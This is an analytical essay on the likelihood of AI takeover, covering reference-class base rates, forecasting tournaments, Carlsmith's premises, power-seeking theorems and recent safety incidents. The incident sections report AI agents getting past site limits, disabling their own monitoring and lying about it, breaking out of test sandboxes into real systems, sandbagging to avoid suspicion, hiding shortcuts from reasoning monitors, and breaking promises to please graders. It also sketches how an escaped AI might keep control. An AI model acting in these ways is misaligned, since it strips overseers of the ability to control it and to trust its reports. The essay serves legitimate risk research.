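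- **Cost.** What would the precaution cost, including benefits forgone and any new risks, and what share of the danger would it remove? A measure that people can withdraw, or that produces evidence about the danger, is easier to justify than a permanent one.
- **Time for warning.** Would clear signs of danger appear early enough for people to act on them? If so, they can prepare cheaply and save the expensive measures for later, as officials could have done in 1976 by stockpiling vaccine. If the last opportunity comes before the signs do, waiting amounts to accepting the risk.

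## Whether AI takeover has a usable base rate

A reliable base rate for AI takeover would make decisions about precaution much simpler, because people could compare it with the break-even probability and worry less about the mechanism. No takeover has happened, so the rate would have to come from similar events. People have proposed several classes of such events, and the most alarming class implies a risk of extinction more than a thousand times higher than the most reassuring one.

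### The proposed reference classes

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects base rates that might apply to "superhuman AGI", meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Some are estimates of the chance of human extinction, and others of the share of resources that AI would come to control. Neither is quite the chance of takeover, because AI could take control and leave people alive, and people could let AI run most of the economy while keeping the power to stop it.

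| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff estimated | Weighted average over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable one | Share that died out | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might have caused extinction | Chance that such an invention does | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that AI kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged causes of extinction | Chance that such a cause leads to it | 0.005% |
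| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 20% |

The base rate for species depends on which intelligent animals are counted. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaging over all eight lowers the rate to about 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Another important difference is that people design AI and can test it first, whereas mammoths had no such influence over humans. On the other hand, the rate could be too low for AI that improves itself far faster than any animal evolves.

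Conquests resemble takeover more closely, because the losers often survive but no longer decide their own future. In the sixteenth century, small Spanish forces overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires, but the Spanish had many local allies, and smallpox had killed a large part of both populations. Many other expeditions failed, and nobody can calculate a rate from the famous successes without a full list of the failures. Freitas-Groff considered including the disappearance of indigenous peoples but left it out because much of it reflects assimilation rather than extinction.

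No past technology has caused human extinction. To get a rate above zero, Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior that adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance that the next one causes extinction is

0.5 / (n + 1)

Counting nine broad kinds of threatening invention gives a risk estimate of 5%, while counting 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%. The history is the same in both cases, so an analyst could lower the estimate just by listing dynamite and TNT separately. Survivorship bias also affects the count. And none of these inventions could make plans or resist being switched off, the abilities that make people worry about AI.

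Sceptics sometimes use past predictions of doom as the reference class. None has come true, but nobody would survive to see a prediction of extinction come true. Many also came from scripture or astrology, so their failure is weak evidence against arguments that trace a chain of causes. Freitas-Groff uses a better version of this class, limited to threats with some scientific estimate behind them, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The average estimate for these threats is very low. Freitas-Groff expects it to be too low for AI, because a system with goals could pursue the last survivors, unlike an asteroid. It could also be too high, because these threats are better established than the threat from AI.

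There is plenty of data on industrial accidents and product defects, but using it requires a judgment about which defects are comparable to AI takeover. Manufacturers eventually recall more than half of all car models, while only about 1.4% of new drugs leave the market for safety reasons. Neither figure measures how often a defect in an AI system would let it escape control.

Records of AI accidents are almost useless for estimating a base rate for AI takeover. In 2023 Freitas-Groff could find at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone. Fitting a bell curve to the death tolls gives essentially no chance of 8 billion deaths, while fitting a heavy-tailed curve gives up to 1 in 10,000 a year. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit. It is also unclear whether to count all AI companies, of which about 1 in 2,900 had reported a critical incident, or only the major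 ones, of which 1 in 9 had.

Governments and companies are more capable than any individual and control a large share of the world's resources. But they consist of people, and people often give them resources willingly, so their power is a poor guide to how much AI would take against human wishes.

Freitas-Groff concludes that the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Two ways of averaging the same rates give about 4% and 0.03%, so the choice of average changes the answer more than a hundredfold. Freitas-Groff still thinks the exercise shows that the risk is not a Pascal's mugging, and that most of the reference classes don't support a better than even chance of doom. The exercise is most useful for showing what each side relies on. People who expect disaster have to give a lot of weight to what humans did to other animals, and people who consider the risk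 tiny have to treat AI like an asteroid or an ordinary product.

### Four years of chatbots

People have used chatbots widely for about four years without a takeover. By the rule of three, this record only limits the rate to below roughly 0.75 a year. At that rate, the chance of a takeover within the next twelve months would be 53%, so the record rules out almost none of the estimates that people actually hold.

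Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. If people have held a billion conversations with chatbots, the limit is 3 takeovers per billion conversations. That rate is low, but if people hold another billion conversations next year, the limit for that year is 3 takeovers.

Even the limit of 0.75 depends on the assumption that future systems will resemble past ones. The chatbots of 2023 could not have taken over even if they had been inclined to, so we can't infer from their record how a more capable system would behave.

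### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no known method can give governments a usable probability of extinction from AI. They consider estimates from past events (inductive), from theory (deductive) and from personal judgement (subjective), and find that all three fail.

They object that AI resembles its proposed reference classes too little for inductive estimates to work. For car accidents, they suggest, the choice of data might change an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are harder to classify, and extinction from AI is harder still. They say the main uncertainties are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and that the extinction of animals is not evidence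 about either. This is a little too strong, because the fate of other species is some evidence about what happens when a more capable species arrives. But the spread in Freitas-Groff's results supports their view that such evidence cannot produce a dependable number.

Deductive estimates need a reliable theory. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, for which scientists have such a theory because an impact is a purely physical event. For AI, the unknowns are how the technology will progress and how people will govern it, and nobody has a tested model of either. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far weaker than those about asteroids, and the assumption doesn't address loss of control.

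The contrast with asteroids is right, even though asteroid estimates are imprecise. Uncertainty about how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe is alone enough to change the estimated rate of such catastrophes by a factor of 150. The estimates are still useful because even the highest rate means only about a 0.05% chance per century. Estimates for AI vary by a similar factor, but they run from well under 1% to well over 10%, and the two ends would justify very different policies.

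That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons forecasters gave in a large 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, such as AI cooling the planet to make its computers run faster.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is not enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of a rare risk, because people who exaggerate such risks can't be identified from their track records. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and the effect on their scores is tiny. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under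 another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster will score higher.

These enormous figures come from mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose the second forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events that each have a one in a million chance. If 1% were right, we would expect three to happen. Almost certainly none will, which is fairly strong evidence that the forecaster exaggerates. A tournament could therefore detect the bias by asking hundreds of questions about rare events, but doing well on those questions wouldn't establish that a forecaster was also right about AI.

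Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and because some communities treat a high estimate as a sign of commitment. They add that one popular scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for assigning zero probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster will report a number near the top of their range. This last argument is weaker, because someone who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right number for calculating an expected loss.

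AI as Normal Technology republished the essay in autumn 2026 under the title *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. A new introduction says that current estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan advises a panel that makes other forecasts about AI.

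### Whether unreliable numbers favour either side

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. A critic who calls the risk "negligible" might mean 1% or one in a million, and readers can't tell which. Numbers also let people with very different views say in advance how much a particular event, such as an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, would change their minds. Both points are good reasons to make forecasts. But Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of forecasts, not to forecasting as research, and stating a guess clearly doesn't make it better supported.

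A more serious reply is that unreliable estimates don't support confidence in safety either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. The commenter accepted their advice to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high.

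Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that anyone who wants to restrict others must justify the restriction, so doubt counts against it. This principle sets the burden of proof and doesn't make takeover any less likely. Someone who rejects the principle can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasts and still support burdensome precautions.

Low forecasts can mislead for another reason. A comment on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to restrict AI before it becomes dangerous. Using their forecasts to argue against restrictions would be circular, like cancelling a sea wall because engineers expect few floods once it is built.

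### What the forecasting studies found

The studies have produced very different numbers, partly because they asked different people about different outcomes. All the figures here are medians.

| Date | Forecasters | Outcome caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Human extinction by 2100 | 0.38%; 3% |
| 2022 | Superforecasters; AI experts | Death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13%; 12% |
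| 2023 | Sceptics; concerned experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12%; 20% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| 2024 | AI researchers | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |
| 2026 | AI experts | Death of over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid |

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar describes it as a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on forecasts from June to October. They had a financial incentive to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

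The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, then tried to find out why people disagreed. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics who were not. The worried participants were all experts, recruited through the study's funder and the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

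The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. Both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%, but the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

Much of the dispute was about reference classes. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, although they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. Their distrust is partly justified, because long arguments often contain mistakes, but slow change in the past is weak evidence about a technology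 that might speed up change itself.

The institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. The institute's definition of catastrophe required extinction, or a collapse in population or the economy lasting a million years. If AI took control and kept people alive in a rich economy, that would not have counted as a catastrophe.

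By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, including whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, though, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change. Forecasters' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how likely they thought a long-term catastrophe was.

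These results weaken a claim by Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote that if anyone deserved trust, it was the superforecasters and not the AI experts. The superforecasters did worse on the AI questions, but there were only four, and a single unexpected burst of progress could explain all four errors. The lack of correlation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument, because we can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term estimate to believe.

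Newer studies haven't narrowed the range much. The last row of the table comes from a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts also gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. So people who disagree about whether AI will end humanity mostly expect it to cause serious accidents. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that losses of this size might teach us something about larger risks. Astronomers use fireballs in this way to estimate the rate of larger impacts, but the method works only if large and small events have the same kind of cause. That may not be true of AI, since a chatbot's mistake in a power station may have little in common with a deliberate attempt to escape control.

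Surveys of AI researchers are bigger but less careful. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article, reports that the median estimate in the December 2024 survey was twice that of the year before. Only 10% of the people invited responded, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading companies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is modest evidence against a large bias. Who responds can matter a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject at Harvard, and their median answer was about 50%.

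Agreement between forecasts is not always evidence that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median estimate of 10%, and that nearly all their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models were probably trained on published surveys of researchers, so their answers add little to those surveys.

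In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions about AI are guesses, and she has written that they vary so much because "we are clueless". The wide variation shows that most of the forecasters must be badly wrong, but not whether their estimates are too high or too low.

### Whether evidence short of a catastrophe can settle the matter

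*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) argues that disagreements like these about AI may not shrink as evidence accumulates, even among perfectly rational people with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it given the evidence. By this definition, the chance of doom from AI is not canonical, unlike the chance of a large asteroid impact, where new observations of orbits move everyone towards the same figure.

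The argument starts from Bayes' rule, here in the form

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if AI is unsafe) / P(evidence if AI is safe)

Suppose one person gives a 50% chance that AI is unsafe and another gives 1%, and then a year passes without a catastrophe. If such a year was 98% likely given unsafe AI and certain given safe AI, the *likelihood ratio* is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.98. The two estimates become 49.5% and 0.98%. Because the ratio is so close to 1, each person's estimate still depends mostly on where they started.

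The starting probabilities depend on the framework, because each framework makes some stories simpler to tell than others, and simpler stories seem more probable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky answered with a parable in which people welcome an approaching asteroid because they hope it will make them immortal. It is easy to describe a good outcome in terms of the surgery and a disaster in terms of the asteroid. The difficulty of translating one framework into the other limits how far the resulting probabilities can differ, but that limit can be very large.

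New evidence can even widen disagreement about how likely an AI takeover is. If a company's AI finds many security flaws in software, one person may raise their estimate because they conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control it, while another may lower theirs because they expect the shock to make governments act in time.

If doom means a *permanent* loss of humanity's potential, no finite observation can confirm it, because people might always recover later. This is a problem for anyone who wants an exact probability, but it matters much less for policy. A government would want to prevent AI from controlling people for a century even if they would eventually regain control.

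The mathematics assumes that the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. Whether it does for AI depends on what evidence people can collect. The assumption is reasonable for a year without a catastrophe. It is also reasonable for good behaviour by a system that might be waiting until it is strong enough to win, because an unsafe system that was waiting would behave just as a safe one does. The assumption may also hold where people disagree mainly about how governments would respond to a danger they have never faced.

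Evidence can bring people with different estimates of takeover risk closer together when their hypotheses predict different results for a single step toward takeover. For example, someone who thinks training often gives AI unintended goals should expect experiments to find such goals more often than someone who thinks this is rare. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of a worrying result if AI is unsafe and a 20% chance if it is safe. One worrying result would raise a 1% estimate that AI is unsafe to about 4%, and five independent ones would raise it to 91%. The same five results would raise a 50% estimate to 99.9%, so the two people would nearly agree. Five versions of the same experiment would count for much less, because they could share a flaw.

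*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* similarly recommends that rival camps agree beforehand on an event that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on whether it would raise or lower their estimates. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 found that this is possible. One of its best questions was whether independent testers would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would be more worried if testers found this, and the worried group would be less worried if they didn't. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

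That estimate predates most of the relevant tests, but there is good reason to expect views to converge slowly. If takeover requires three steps, and experiments persuade everyone that the first two will happen, two people who give the last step a 50% and a 0.1% chance still disagree about takeover by a factor of 500. Researchers can safely test in a laboratory whether an AI system tries to avoid shutdown, but not whether people could regain control of the world from a system that had already escaped.

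## How well the mechanism of AI takeover is understood

Without a usable base rate, the case for expecting an AI takeover depends on its mechanism. The best-known account is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists its six premises before criticising the argument. The last premise is that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, which concerns how bad a takeover would be and not whether one will happen. The rest amount to a chain of five steps:

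1. Companies build very capable AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.
2. Training gives some of these agents aims their makers did not intend.
3. Power and freedom from correction would serve most such aims, so the agents seek both.
4. The safeguards against this fail.
5. People lose control everywhere, and they never regain it.

Carlsmith estimates how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, which avoids treating connected steps as independent. He first put the probability that all the premises are true at about 5%, and later at over 10%. These estimates are personal judgements, like those of other forecasters, so the quality of the argument depends on the evidence for each step.

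Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as biased software and misinformation. This objection does not dispute any of the five steps, so takeover would be no less likely even if the critics were right. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) also finds little support for the objection. California's governor, for example, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

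### Whether companies will build capable enough agents

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its *time horizon*, the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

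Companies have reasons to keep developing AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents at $2,400 a day in October. The median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months.

AI is also speeding up AI development. METR spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still directed the work. Outsiders can't easily check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI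 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Sceptics reply that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI's and Google's own records to estimate the length of research task that agents complete 80% of the time. The estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while projections from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because an expert who knows a project works faster than the people timed for the benchmarks.

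The gap is smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on real work is perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. Agents therefore seem to be weakest at working reliably, which matters for takeover because one visible mistake could expose the attempt.

Agents are also weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A takeover would be a long project requiring many such judgements, which is a good reason to doubt that present agents could manage one. It is a poor reason to doubt that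 later agents could, because the success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, from 23% in March.

### Whether training produces unintended aims

Developers train a model by rewarding outputs that score well, and the model may learn to pursue something that merely accompanies a high score. One cause is a badly chosen reward. Researchers rewarded a simulated gardener when it saw few dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. A well-chosen reward can also teach the wrong aim if pursuing that aim earns the reward during training. In another experiment, an agent that had to open chests with keys learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

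Thorstad objects that these were very simple systems, whereas a modern language model can interpret what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

Knowing what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it, however. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models learn to please their *grader*, the automated process that scores their outputs. This is difficult to detect, because a model that aims to please the grader and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The team separated the two in three steps:

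1. They took two copies of the same version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run without safety training.
2. They trained each copy on invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other set implied the reverse.
3. They gave both copies coding tasks that forced a choice between finishing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

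An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, a difference of 16 percentage points. For a version from late in the run, the figures were 87% and 9%, a difference of 78 points. The late version often wrote out the choice in its reasoning, so it wasn't breaking its promises by oversight.

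The experiment is good evidence that training can produce an aim nobody intended. It is weaker evidence about the models people use, because developers normally add safety training. Højmark and colleagues worry that safety training may only teach a model what safety graders reward, and that most tests would not distinguish this from a real change of aims. The upward trend they found was clearer on some tasks than on others.

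Thorstad's better objection is that an unintended aim must be extreme to lead to a takeover. Nobody would fear a system that valued green tea slightly too much. A system would have to care so little about people, or so much about something else, that it found disempowering humanity acceptable. Breaking a promise to finish some code is far less extreme, and no experiment has shown an aim as extreme as a takeover would require.

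### Whether most aims would lead to seeking power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some means are useful for almost any goal, including staying in operation, protecting one's goals from change and acquiring resources. This is the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Thorstad points out that people use it to support three different claims:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
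- A wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
- They would pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The takeover argument depends on the last and strongest claim. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the thesis a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their model is an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

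Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily later rewards count, and E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Suppose the reward in each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that has been permanently shut down has a power of 0.5, the average reward for being shut down. An agent that can choose among nine permanent outcomes has a power of 0.9, because it can pick the best of the nine.

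Turner's group proved that a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, for most reward functions, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means most of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. For example, if an agent cares only about the final outcome and shutdown is one of ten possible outcomes, it accepts shutdown only when shutdown has the highest reward, which happens in one shuffle out of ten.

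The proofs are sound, but critics think they establish much less than a tendency to take over. Thorstad has three objections:

- **What the theorems are about.** Avoiding shutdown would help a system that already wanted to disempower people, but a wish to avoid shutdown doesn't imply a wish to disempower anyone. In the theorems, "power" means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, and those goals could include helping people or saving whales.
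- **How the states are counted.** Suppose designers replace shutdown with a sleep mode of 90 harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in different ways. Now 90 of the 99 outcomes are in sleep mode, and 91% of shuffles favour entering it. If a sensible agent would see through this trick and treat all 90 states as one, counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour.
- **Whether shuffling matters.** Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most shuffles of a kind person's values among these four outcomes would favour a crime. That doesn't make the person likely to commit one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random.

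Turner also softened an early summary of the results in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, because one of the links he had shown between power and convergence was "a bit tautological".

Gallow asks in *Instrumental Divergence* what rationality alone implies when an agent's desires are random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but that disempowering humanity might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Philosophers disagree even about the bias towards keeping one's desires. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

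The theorems show that avoiding shutdown would be common if training picked aims at random. Real training could make it rarer, because developers reward models for deferring to people. It could also make it more common, because developers reward models for finishing tasks, and a model can't finish a task after someone shuts it down.

AI agents have gained access or avoided oversight in small, real cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that got past technical limits and payment barriers and submitted forms they should not have, on real websites including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic found minimal harm. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that a model that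 couldn't finish a task as given worked around the restriction instead of stopping.

OpenAI described more worrying behaviour the same month. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

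Persistence doesn't explain these cases away, because the instrumental convergence thesis predicts it. According to the thesis, a system with no interest in power for its own sake will still gain access or remove obstacles when that helps with a task. The cases support this modest version of the thesis, but they don't show that a system would seriously harm people to keep its access. Asking the model can't settle that question. Anthropic warns that a model's explanations are not a reliable guide to its motives, according to the Russian article *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026).

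### Whether safeguards would fail

Many sceptics accept that AI might acquire bad aims but expect people to stop it. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, suggested in 2016 that people would notice if an AI tried to wipe them out and would turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Blake Richards and others add that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and they would have many chances to reconsider before building one.

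Swoboda and colleagues use the name "checkpoints argument" for the claim that people will have chances to stop an AI takeover. They agree that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, but doubt that they could afterwards, because a system far better than people at planning and persuasion could obtain money, resources and human help. This doubt rests partly on how superintelligence is defined. A system better than people at nearly everything would probably outwit them, but a real system might be superb at programming and mediocre at persuasion. The chances to intervene before superintelligence are more promising, but they help only if people recognise them and competing companies act on them.

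They also examine the claim that the real danger is human failings such as carelessness and malice, so society should address those instead of takeover. They answer that some risks could arise without any obvious failing, for example when separate research teams make discoveries that are dangerous only in combination. A defender could call that a failing too, but then every technological accident is due to human failings, and the claim is no help in choosing precautions.

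Some safeguards have already failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the first three cases by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a test and broken into the AI company Hugging Face.

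Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is reassuring, but we can't divide four by 481 million to get a rate of misbehaviour, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach a real system. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of them for closer review.

Experts disagree about how much to blame the models. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in the field would see Anthropic's precautions as "sloppy". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accepts that security failed but also blames the models for motivated reasoning and for a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Both explanations are probably right, because tighter security would have prevented the break-ins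 and a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that its targets were real.

These failures are only weak evidence that an AI could defeat serious safeguards, since the models didn't have to outwit anyone to get onto the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately left out the protections against hacking that it builds into released models. There is a little evidence of models hiding what they do. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a problem, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

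Developers caught that case by reading the model's written reasoning, but they can damage this safeguard by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

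Other results are more encouraging. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests Google built to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. METR judged in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately hiding its abilities, though it often cheated on tasks. These findings count against the idea that every capable model is secretly working against its overseers.

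Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model can tell when it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a choice between user and grader as a test and gave the answer they expected the testers to want. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model would sabotage monitoring if it could get away with it. If such a model would pass the test half the time and a harmless one would always pass, a pass lowers our estimate only to about 5%.

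Companies also strengthen their safeguards after failures. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security work, isolated its riskiest tests more thoroughly and added a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen. Reactor owners similarly learned from Three Mile Island. Learning from failures works as long as somebody notices each one and it is small enough to survive.

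### Whether a loss of control could be global and lasting

Nobody has direct evidence that an AI system could take control of the world or keep it. In every known incident, people stopped the agent or its task ended, and human institutions carried on as before.

The theory of AI takeover is least developed on how AI systems would keep control. They would have to survive attempts by governments and companies to shut them down, then run or replace the power stations, chip factories and mines that computers depend on. They could do some of this by paying, persuading or threatening people. Advocates argue that a system more capable than all its opponents would find a way, much as a grandmaster will beat a beginner even though nobody can predict the moves. The comparison supports the general prediction, but chess has fixed rules and equal starting positions. In a real conflict, people would start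 with control of the electricity, the buildings and the armed forces.

The objection that AI depends on people weakens as people hand over more control to it. If AI already ran most factories, laboratories and weapons, a takeover might require little more than a refusal to obey. The objection is therefore strong for a system that escaped this year and weaker for one that escaped after decades of automation.

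People also mean different things by disempowerment. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three senses of the word and argues that in several of them disempowerment could fall well short of catastrophe.

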